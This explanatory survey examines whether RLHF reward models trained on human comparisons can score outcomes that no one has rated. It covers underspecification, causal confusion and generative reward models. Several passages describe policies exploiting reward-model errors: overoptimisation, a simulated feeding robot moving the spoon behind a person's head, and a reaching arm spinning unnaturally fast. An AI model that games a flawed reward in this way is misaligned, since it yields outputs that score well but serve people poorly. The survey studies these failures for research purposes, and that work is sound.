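# Whether reward models trained on human ratings can value outcomes no one has rated

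## What a reward model learns from ratings, and what counts as an unfamiliar outcome

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an outcome, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, after training on human judgments of other outcomes. AI developers use reward models for tasks where people can usually recognise a good result, such as a clear summary or a helpful reply, but would struggle to define one. Developers ask people to judge examples, train a network to predict those judgments, and then use the network's scores in place of human judgments. The best-known method that relies on these scores, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

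The people who rate outcomes, here called evaluators, see only a small share of what the reward model will later score. Researchers disagree about how far to trust its scores for outcomes unlike those the evaluators rated.

### From comparisons to a score

Evaluators usually compare outcomes rather than grade them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a practical reason, which is that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI showed evaluators Reddit posts, each with a pair of summaries, and asked which summary was better. The dataset they released contains 64,832 such comparisons.

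The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every outcome has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an evaluator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that evaluators will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

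To build the network, developers typically take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The network scores both responses in a rated pair, and the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the evaluator chose A and 1.31 when the evaluator chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses wherever the evaluators were consistent. In the simplest version, as Liu and colleagues show, the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text, and training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

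These scores have no natural zero, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant for each prompt (the question or instruction that the response answers) would fit the ratings exactly as well. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt, and doesn't show that the response is good. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

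A trained reward model returns a score for anything it can encode, even if no one has rated anything like it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines the reward model as a function from prompts and responses to real numbers, where a prompt or a response can be any sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model will therefore score an essay in a language that none of the evaluators read, or a string of random characters. The score doesn't show whether it rests on thousands of ratings of similar responses or on none.

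### How developers use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n. A language model, called the policy in this setting, writes n responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which responses reach the user without changing the policy. Researchers measure the shift in responses with the KL divergence, a measure of how far output probabilities have moved from their starting point. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues cite. The bound is about 1.8 for sixteen samples and 3.2 for sixty-four, so quadrupling the number of samples less than doubles it.

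Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and a response y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times more likely than the starting model to write some response, that response loses about 0.23 points. The average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence.

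One purpose of the KL penalty has always been to keep the policy away from unfamiliar outcomes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) says it keeps the policy near "the range where r [the reward model] is valid". Stiennon and colleagues say it preserves variety in the policy's writing and keeps its outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents the penalty as typical of RLHF and says that without it, a policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

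However, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves. According to Liu and colleagues, the policy that maximises the penalised score gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability relative to its rivals by about 22,000. The multiplier is the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or a mistake by the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a policy close to the starting model may not be close to the rated outcomes, because the evaluators have often judged a different system's responses. Developers also want the policy to move when the improvement is real, so a penalty strong enough to rule out every unfamiliar response would defeat the purpose of training.

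Training a policy on the reward model's scores therefore changes the responses the reward model has to score. Ackermann and colleagues trace this change through the usual procedure. Reinforcement learning starts with the same model whose responses the evaluators compared. Each update changes how the policy writes, and the scoring function that best fitted the old responses is generally no longer the best fit for the new ones. In their analysis, even unlimited ratings of the old responses don't fix this if the network cannot represent the evaluators' preferences perfectly, which they take to be the normal case. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift.

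### Four kinds of unfamiliar outcome

Researchers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". The term covers at least four situations, and a reward model's success in one is only weak evidence that it will succeed in the others.

A situation or prompt can be new while the response is of a familiar kind. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately created such a case by collecting ratings of summaries of Reddit posts and then applying the resulting systems to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

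A response can be unfamiliar even when the prompt is ordinary. The Reddit project kept only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so its ratings contain almost nothing about two-page summaries. Responses can also be unfamiliar because they come from a different model. In one of the datasets that Eisenstein and colleagues used, evaluators had compared answers from a model with 52 billion parameters, but the reward model later scored responses from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, so it was scoring another system's writing even before optimisation began.

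Suppose a reward model overrates some unfamiliar responses and underrates others. In a random sample these errors partly cancel, but a search for high scores picks out the overrated responses. Liu and colleagues observe that an optimised policy can favour outputs that were "rare or entirely absent" in the original ratings, so good average accuracy on those ratings is little guarantee of accuracy on the outputs the search finds. Researchers use the term overoptimisation when the search continues until real quality falls while the score still rises.

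Finally, evaluators are not competent to judge some outcomes. Someone who has read a Reddit post can say which of two summaries is more faithful to it, but given two long proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, the same person can at best say which one looks more convincing. New ratings can make a new prompt or style of answer familiar to the reward model, but they help much less with the proofs unless the evaluators first get expertise, time or a tool for checking them.

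These situations often coincide. For example, a policy searching for high scores on mathematics prompts may produce a long proof in an unusual style that no evaluator can follow.

### Missing data and disagreeing evaluators

A reward model can be unreliable because evaluators disagree or because nobody has supplied the relevant data, and these problems have different remedies. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on a subset of comparisons, their hired evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even the people who designed the task therefore disagreed on about one pair in four. More ratings would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not remove it.

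Some models of human judgment represent this noise directly. Liu and colleagues describe one approach that multiplies the difference in scores by a number representing the evaluator's reliability. For the pair with scores of 2 and 1, a reliability of 3 raises the predicted preference for A from 73% to 95%, and a reliability of 0 lowers it to 50%. They also point out that a single number per evaluator is limited, because the same person may be dependable on some prompts and much less so on others.

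Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, and the right data would reduce it. In the simplest reward model, a weighted sum of features, a rated pair provides information only about the weights of features on which its two responses differ. If the two responses in every rated pair have the same value for some feature, the ratings provide no information about that feature's weight, however many there are. Reward models that fit the ratings equally well can then give different scores to a response in which the feature is prominent, which is called underspecification.

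The Bradley-Terry probability does not distinguish disagreement among evaluators from a lack of relevant ratings. A prediction of 50% may describe a pair on which thousands of evaluators split evenly, or a pair with features that the ratings never tested. A prediction of 95% can also occur without relevant data, since a large difference in scores may come from extrapolation.

### Why designers depend on generalisation

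Developers cannot avoid these problems by having evaluators judge every possible outcome, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a common size, there are about 10^225 different sequences of 48 tokens, the length of a short Reddit summary. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber any set of comparisons that people could make.

Some valuable outcomes do not exist when the ratings are made, so no one can list them for evaluators beforehand. One example is the 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos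 criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that a group may include consequences or alternative proofs of one result, so 722 is not a count of solved problems. Some of the questions may also have been new. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's query about this.

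The checks described in these reports came from mathematicians and from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. No reward model was involved, but the checks show how hard it can be to judge a new outcome even after it has occurred. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, Infobae reports, and one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

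Where an automatic check exists, developers can reward correct answers directly, without a learned score for correctness. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to human feedback, since they usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone. For those qualities, developers still rely on a reward model's ability to generalise, and researchers take four positions on whether they should. One is that learned judgments apply to new outcomes, because the features that evaluators respond to also occur in unrated cases. Another is that the ratings don't determine the value of unrated outcomes, because many scoring functions fit the same comparisons but give different scores elsewhere. Some researchers would have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and lower its score where that uncertainty is high, so that a policy gains little from outcomes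 with little relevant data. Others would pay evaluators to rate new outcomes as they arise, which Ackermann and colleagues consider costly and slow.

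## The case that learned judgments carry over to new outcomes

Researchers who expect a reward model's judgments to carry over to unrated outcomes cite how people judge results, what language models learn before any rating begins, and newer reward models that reason from written criteria.

### Judging a result without being able to specify it

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based the research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on the idea that recognising a good result is easier than specifying one. One of their examples is Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. Developers want systems to find solutions like that, but not to exploit bugs in a simulator. Both are surprising ways to reach a high score, and it is hard to write a rule in advance that separates them.

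The proposal in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" rests on two assumptions. The first is that neural networks can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback. The evidence cited is that they have learned fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed route is quick. Similarly, peer reviewers routinely assess research that took far more work to produce. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging the answer may be as hard as answering, though asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging easier.

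If both assumptions hold, evaluators don't need to know how to reach a good outcome. A policy that copies human demonstrations will rarely do much better than the people who gave them. But a policy that is rewarded for results can use methods its evaluators would not have thought of, and a network that has learned the evaluators' standard could reward the results of those methods too.

However, evaluators may not recognise a good outcome when it is strange. Evaluators who saw Move 37 without the rest of the game might well have marked it down. They could recognise the win that followed, but only because the rules of Go define a win. Many outcomes have no defined win. Leike and colleagues list machine code, folded proteins, a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear late, and anything "otherwise unfamiliar to humans", and say that reward modelling with unaided evaluators cannot solve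 such tasks. They propose training assistants on narrower tasks first. An evaluator judging a novel, for example, could use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the prose. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate.

Even if evaluators judge perfectly, the argument also requires the network to extend their ratings to unrated outcomes as they would. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data, and they knew of no principled solution to this problem.

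### Concepts learned before the ratings

Leike and colleagues also suggested that a system that is good at a broad range of real tasks may already have learned concepts close to what users want, such as fairness and cooperation. People would then need much less feedback to communicate their intentions. Reward models now start from language models trained on enormous amounts of text, including many discussions of honesty, harm and relevance. If a network already has a general concept of lying, it only has to learn from the ratings that evaluators mark lies down, and it could then penalise a lie in a kind of answer that no one has rated.

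Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, provide some evidence that learned judgments carry over to new outcomes. They trained Llama models on pairs of responses without showing which response people preferred, before training them on ratings. They tested how well the models predicted people's preferences between summaries after training on 5,000 rated pairs. A model that skipped the unlabelled stage was 56.5% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding an unlabelled stage with summarisation material filtered out raised accuracy to 67.4%, so unrated text helped even when it came from other subjects. With an unlabelled stage made up of summaries, accuracy was 74.7%.

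The 56.5% result is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, though, because that model also started from a pretrained language model. 5,000 ratings were not enough for it to use whatever concepts it had. Wang and colleagues think ordinary pretraining does not teach a model enough about how responses relate to prompts, and that their extra stage teaches this.

A more serious objection is that a reward model may learn the wrong concepts from the ratings. A language model also represents length, confident tone and neat formatting, which often accompany quality in rated pairs. A reward model that relies on these features can fit the ratings well and then fail when a poor answer is long and confident.

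In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by changing the training pairs. In their experiments a larger language model, the teacher, replaces human evaluators, and a small reward model with 3 billion parameters learns from its judgments. Usually the teacher compares two independently written answers, which may differ in many irrelevant ways. In RM-Distiller the teacher corrects the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. For example, a rejected answer on how to get the last element of a Python list recommends L[0], which returns the first element, and the corrected answer changes only the index, to L[-1]. The teacher also gives numerical scores, and the small model learns to reproduce the gap between them. The small model continues to train on predicting the teacher's text, to preserve its knowledge of language.

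EvalBiasBench tests whether superficial features mislead a judge. With GPT-4o as teacher, the usual procedure produced a reward model that was right only 30.0% of the time, well below guessing, and RM-Distiller raised this to 57.5%. With Qwen3-14B as teacher, RM-Distiller raised accuracy from 47.5% to 63.8%. IFBench tests whether a judge detects that a response has broken the constraints in its instructions. On this benchmark, RM-Distiller raised accuracy from 50.2% to 57.9% with GPT-4o and from 52.5% to 57.7% with Qwen3-14B.

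All these reward models started from the same pretrained network, so they began with the same concepts. After training on the usual pairs, one of them relied on cues that were misleading in 70% of the bias tests. Training on better pairs corrected much of this, which suggests that the network already had more useful concepts, but the corrected models were still wrong in more than a third of cases on both tests. The correction also requires a teacher that can already tell which differences matter, and there may be no such teacher for an unfamiliar outcome.

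### How a generative reward model produces a score

Most of the reward models described so far end in a layer that outputs a single number as the score, without giving reasons for it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, that layer computes the score from the language model's internal representation of the response's last token.

A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and produces its judgment as text. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the developer gives the model the user's prompt, two responses, and an instruction to return "A" or "B" for whichever response is better on quality, relevance and clarity. The model assigns a probability to each letter, and training raises the probability of the letter that matches the evaluator's choice.

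Many newer versions write out their reasoning before the letter. This reasoning may be a list of criteria, a check of the solution or a critique (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *RM-OPD*). Each new token depends on everything the model has already written, so the reasoning can change the verdict.

The developer then needs a number for training or ranking. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the logarithm of the probability of the verdict token. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out that the Bradley-Terry formula can also be inverted to turn a probability p into a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)), so a 73% preference for A is a lead of about 1 point. To score a single response, Wang and colleagues have a language model write a reference answer to compare it with. Because position can bias the verdict, they run the comparison in both orders and average the results,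 so a response that wins with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.7 in the other scores 0.75.

*E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the criteria explicit. Its model, built at Alibaba to judge shopping assistants, writes criteria for each request and gives them weights that add up to one. It scores both responses on each criterion, and a fixed formula adds up the weighted scores. Suppose a shopper wants a laptop, and the model gives price a weight of 0.6 and battery life 0.4. A recommendation that scores 9 on price and 4 on battery life gets 7.0, and a second that scores 6 and 9 gets 7.2 and wins. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals would be 7.5 and 6.9, and the first would win.

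*RRC* (2026) reports that when a model reasons before giving a verdict, the verdict's probability often collapses to close to 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning has already determined which response wins. The probability is then a poor measure of how much better that response is. *RRC* concludes that generative models are better suited to ranking responses than to scoring them.

### Comparisons on unfamiliar tasks

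Written criteria seem well suited to unfamiliar outcomes because a criterion such as "every factual claim has support" does not refer to any particular case. *Think-RM* (2025) lists stronger generalisation to unfamiliar inputs as an advantage of generative reward models.

In an early result of this kind, Mahan and colleagues found in 2024 that their generative models roughly matched Bradley-Terry models on data like the training set and beat them by 10% to 45% on unfamiliar tasks. Later comparisons were more tightly controlled. Wang and colleagues trained both designs from the same language model on the same ratings, and Sun and colleagues did the same for shopping, although their generative model also learned from written evaluations by GPT-5.6-Sol. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the first two rows, the unfamiliar test is RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. In the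 third, it is shopping behaviour or product categories absent from training.

| Comparison | Familiar test, single-number | Familiar test, generative | Unfamiliar test, single-number | Unfamiliar test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 69.3 | 66.8 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 68.3 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 27 billion parameters | 68.7 | 85.9 | 67.9 | 80.4 |

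In the first two rows, the single-number model does better than the generative models on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data, as expected if it had overfitted the ratings. The generative models in those rows returned only a letter, so written reasoning cannot explain their advantage on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a network directly on score differences encourages overfitting. Generative training samples are noisier and more varied because each contains an instruction and two responses, and they think this makes the task harder and pushes the model to generalise. Their full method, which adds the unlabelled stage, reached 85.1% on RewardBench with the larger model.

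Sun and colleagues tested the written evaluations more directly by training a 9-billion-parameter model either on preferences alone or on complete evaluations with criteria, scores and reasons. The evaluations raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on standard cases and by 12.5 points on unfamiliar ones, for which the model had no directly relevant ratings. However, the unfamiliar set has only 56 items, so the 12.5-point gain is a rise from 30 correct answers to 37.

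A generative design doesn't guarantee transfer either. On the same 56 items, generative reward models that other groups had released scored between 21% and 45%, while three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-number model, scored between 68% and 79%. Part of the gap comes from the marking, which counts an answer only if the judge chooses correctly with the responses in both orders. A model that scores each response separately automatically makes the same choice in both. The best Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, also beat the finished 9-billion-parameter version of E-GenRM, by 78.6% to 75.0%. Zhou and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model as having 40 million training samples, so very broad ratings may sometimes help transfer as much as written criteria do.

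Su and colleagues trained generative reward models on 74,000 rated pairs from mathematics, code and safety, then tested them on other tasks. In RM-OPD, a separate specialist model learns each subject, and one model then learns from the specialists' token-by-token corrections to its own critiques. The comparison model learned all three subjects together through reinforcement learning. On ordinary chat, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, 1.6 points above the base model's 59.4% before this training, while the comparison model scored 58.1%. On creative writing, the result depended on the form of the test. RM-OPD scored 52.3% at picking the best of several pieces, 5.3 points above the comparison model, but 65.0% at judging pairs, where the comparison model scored 67.7%.

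Another of their experiments shows that transfer can be uneven. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code from 86.8% to 91.6% but lowered accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Checking a proof or a program involves following steps, while judging whether a request is dangerous depends on other considerations.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a clearer pattern in value models, which predict how well a partly written solution will turn out. Compared with the alternative, the generative version had a modest advantage on problems like those in training and less than half the error on a harder mathematics competition. These models predict task success rather than human approval, so the finding supports generative reward models only by analogy.

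A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test may also fail to train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of short stories, using a larger model trained on Reddit votes as the reference. At every size tested, judges that reasoned first agreed with the reference on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But policies trained on preferences from the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak quality, as measured by the reference, in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning itself may not be responsible, and a limited follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive.

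### Criteria need interpreting

Even a sensible criterion can be applied in more than one way. Mahan and colleagues describe a user who asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. A language model without preference training considered helpfulness and gave the longer list credit for being more comprehensive. After training on preferences, a model favoured the shorter answer because the user had asked for two. Either judgment could count as a judgment of helpfulness, and the preference training favoured one reading. In an unfamiliar case, the existing ratings may not favour any reading.

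The effect of criteria also depends on which model applies them. Sun and colleagues tried several ways of prompting language models to judge shopping responses. Writing new criteria for each request raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 55.0% to 65.7% but lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's from 69.2% to 54.7%. Using a single set of criteria for the whole dataset lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 40.8% and raised GPT-5.6-Sol's to 75.1%.

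A plausible list of criteria is also not good evidence that a verdict is correct. In the last stage of training E-GenRM, Sun and colleagues concentrated on pairs of products that both met the shopper's stated requirements. The model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases was 75.0%, compared with 66.1% after ordinary further training, even though its criteria overlapped less with the teacher's reference list (17.0%, compared with 22.7%).

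Defenders of generative models can reply that written reasons at least give developers something to check. During E-GenRM's training, a second model compared the factual claims under each criterion with product data and the shopper's history. Average accuracy after this stage was 73.2% with the check and 70.2% without it. Such checking also works for unrated cases if the facts are available. It can catch a wrong price but cannot determine how much the price should matter to the shopper.

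## The case that ratings leave the value of unrated outcomes open

Suppose a reward model scores answers by two features, accuracy (x₁) and confidence of tone (x₂), and the two were equal in every answer the evaluators rated, so that accurate answers sounded confident and inaccurate ones sounded hesitant. Many scoring functions then fit the ratings equally well. The table applies three of them to two rated answers and one unrated answer.

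| Answer | x₁ | x₂ | Score under 2x₁ | Score under x₁ + x₂ | Score under 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rated | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unrated | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The unrated answer is completely inaccurate and very confident. Against the better of the two rated answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 0.2% chance of winning under the first function, 27% under the second and 98% under the third. More ratings of the same kind would not narrow this range, because any function of the form a·x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂ fits them all, and changing a can give the unrated answer any score. Evaluators could separate the three functions by comparing an answer with features (2, 1) to one with features (1, 2). These answers score 4 and 2 under the first function, 3 each under the second, and 2 and 4 under the third.

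Training still returns one function, so something other than the ratings has to select it. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, every training step changes their weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights never changes. If both weights start at 0, training ends at x₁ + x₂. Starting weights of 1 and −1 lead to 2x₁, and −1 and 1 lead to 2x₂. The result also depends on scale. If the network represents tone with numbers ten times as large and both weights start at 0, training ends at about 0.02x₁ + 1.98x₂ in the original units, and the unrated answer scores 9.9. Researchers use the term inductive bias for the tendencies that come from a network's design, starting point and training procedure rather than from the data.

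Researchers who doubt that scores carry over to unrated outcomes think real ratings have the same problem on a much larger scale. Their doubt is related to the philosophical problem of induction, but for reward models, researchers can work out which functions are consistent with the ratings.

### What unlimited comparisons could settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed this for systems that move through a series of states and receive a reward at each step, as a robot might. In their model, evaluators compare two sequences of steps, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the total reward of each sequence. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward function is only partially identifiable, meaning the data narrow it down to a set of functions rather than one.

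If the evaluators compare complete sequences, two kinds of change to the reward function leave all their choices the same. The first is potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the system enters a state and subtracts it when the system leaves. Over a complete sequence the bonuses cancel, apart from a constant, so the best policy doesn't change. For a chatbot's response that gets a single score at the end, potential shaping adds the same constant to every score. The second is any change to the reward for steps that the system can never take in its environment.

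This second freedom is harmless while the system stays in the environment where the comparisons were made. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the system moves to an environment with very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible and the learned reward will depend mostly on inductive bias.

Comparisons can distinguish some reward functions that other kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations, cannot. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for A and 0 for B average 2, and so do rewards of 2 for each, so an expert's choice of actions cannot show which reward function is correct. In a new environment where the action leads to A 90% of the time, the averages become 3.6 and 2. Comparing sequences ending in A with sequences ending in B would have let evaluators distinguish the two functions.

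Evaluators who sometimes choose the worse outcome can also reveal more than evaluators who never do. Under the formula, how often they choose A over B shows how much higher A scores than B. If they always choose the better outcome, their choices show only the order of the outcomes, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 fit as well as scores of 1, 2 and 300. A policy choosing between a small chance of the best outcome and a safe second-best would act very differently under those two sets of scores. However, this advantage depends on evaluators making mistakes exactly as the formula predicts, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to do so.

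In practice, comparisons constrain the score of an outcome nobody has compared no better than that of an unreachable one, unless it shares features with outcomes people have compared. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA. If the score is a weighted sum of these features, each rated pair constrains one combination of weights, so 4,096 suitably varied pairs could in principle constrain them all. OpenAI collected many times that number of comparisons of Reddit summaries, but extra pairs don't help with features that hardly vary between the summaries. Developers also usually train the whole network rather than only the final weights, so there are far more weights to determine.

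### Equal test results and different behaviour elsewhere

Underspecification, in which models fit the data equally well but disagree elsewhere, affects other kinds of machine learning too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued that it is a common reason models with good test results fail in use.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person is infectious, D. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the first case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give growth of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 5%. In the simulations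 by D'Amour and colleagues, some forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D, which the modeller chooses for convenience, determined the forecast.

They found a similar problem in real data when they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants often occur together, so a predictor can use one variant or a close neighbour with little effect on its accuracy for people like those in the training data, who were mostly British. The predictors performed about equally well on other British participants but varied much more on non-British ones. Performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

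D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading feature improves predictions on the training data. For example, surgeons had drawn ink marks around some skin lesions they suspected were cancerous, and an image classifier learned to rely on the ink. Any network that fits such data as well as possible will use the ink, so all such networks will fail in the same way when it is missing. With underspecification, a sound model fits just as well as the flawed ones, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

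Reward models can learn a bias from their ratings, and they can also disagree about cases the ratings leave open. If evaluators tend to choose longer answers, every reward model that fits their ratings well will probably favour length, and retraining from a new random starting point will not expose the mistake. If length and quality always went together in the rated answers, the ratings would not show which one to reward, and retrained models might disagree about a long, poor answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found such disagreements among 25 reward models that performed similarly on familiar data.

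### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

A reward model can also predict ratings accurately from features that did not cause them, which researchers call causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated robot tasks. They wrote a true reward function for each task and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons, so human error could not explain a failure. They trained one policy on the reward learned from those comparisons and another on the true reward.

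| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the bad policy averaged 277 under the learned reward but −27 under the true reward, while the good policy averaged 124 and 129. The bad policy had learned behaviour that the reward model greatly overrated, so the policies' failure was not due to a lack of training.

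In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most of the training examples the spoon approached from in front of the face, where the signed and absolute distances are equal. The reward model learned to give higher reward for smaller signed distances. The signed distance is 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind it. The learned reward was therefore higher behind the mouth than at it, which gave the robot an incentive to move the spoon behind the person's head.

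The reaching task failed because of a weak correlation between joint speed and high reward in the training examples, which led the reward model to give speed a small positive weight. This weight made little difference within the usual range of speeds, so accuracy on new comparisons remained high. But the policy folded the arm and spun it far faster than in any of the examples, and at that speed the small weight produced a large score.

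*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this problem to CoinRun, a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents trained by reinforcement learning could learn to run right instead of to get the coin. The reward in CoinRun was correct and the error was in the learned policy, whereas in Tien and colleagues' experiments the reward itself was wrong.

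Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed helped a great deal in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the model had misused a relevant feature. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%, so accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality. The networks were small, with two hidden layers and no pretraining, so the experiments don't test whether concepts learned from text would have prevented the mistakes.

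### Why a low average error is not enough

These results are possible because a test measures average error on one set of outcomes, while optimisation can change which outcomes the policy produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on data like its training data and its accuracy on the optimised policy's outputs.

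Suppose one outcome makes up 0.1% of the data and is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 10. This adds only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the model's average error. If every other score is correct and the best alternative is worth just under 10, a policy that maximises the score will always pick the overrated outcome and lose almost 10 points each time. This loss is the policy's regret, the difference between the best available value and the value the policy obtains.

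The same reasoning gives a general limit for a policy that picks the single outcome with the highest score. Write ε for the average error and p for the smallest share of the data that any outcome has. The policy passes over the best outcome only if the reward model underrates it, overrates the chosen one, or both, so regret cannot exceed the sum of those two errors. Each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least p. Therefore

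regret ≤ ε / p

In the example, ε is 0.01 and p is 0.001, so the limit is 10. Reducing the average error to 0.0001 would reduce the limit to 0.1. A low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but only if the data include every outcome the policy could choose, and how low it must be depends on the rarest one. With about 10^225 possible sequences of 48 tokens, some sequence must have a share of 10^−225 or less, which makes the limit useless. If an outcome never occurs in the data, there is no limit. For any average error above zero, a rare enough outcome can have an error of 10 without pushing the average above that level.

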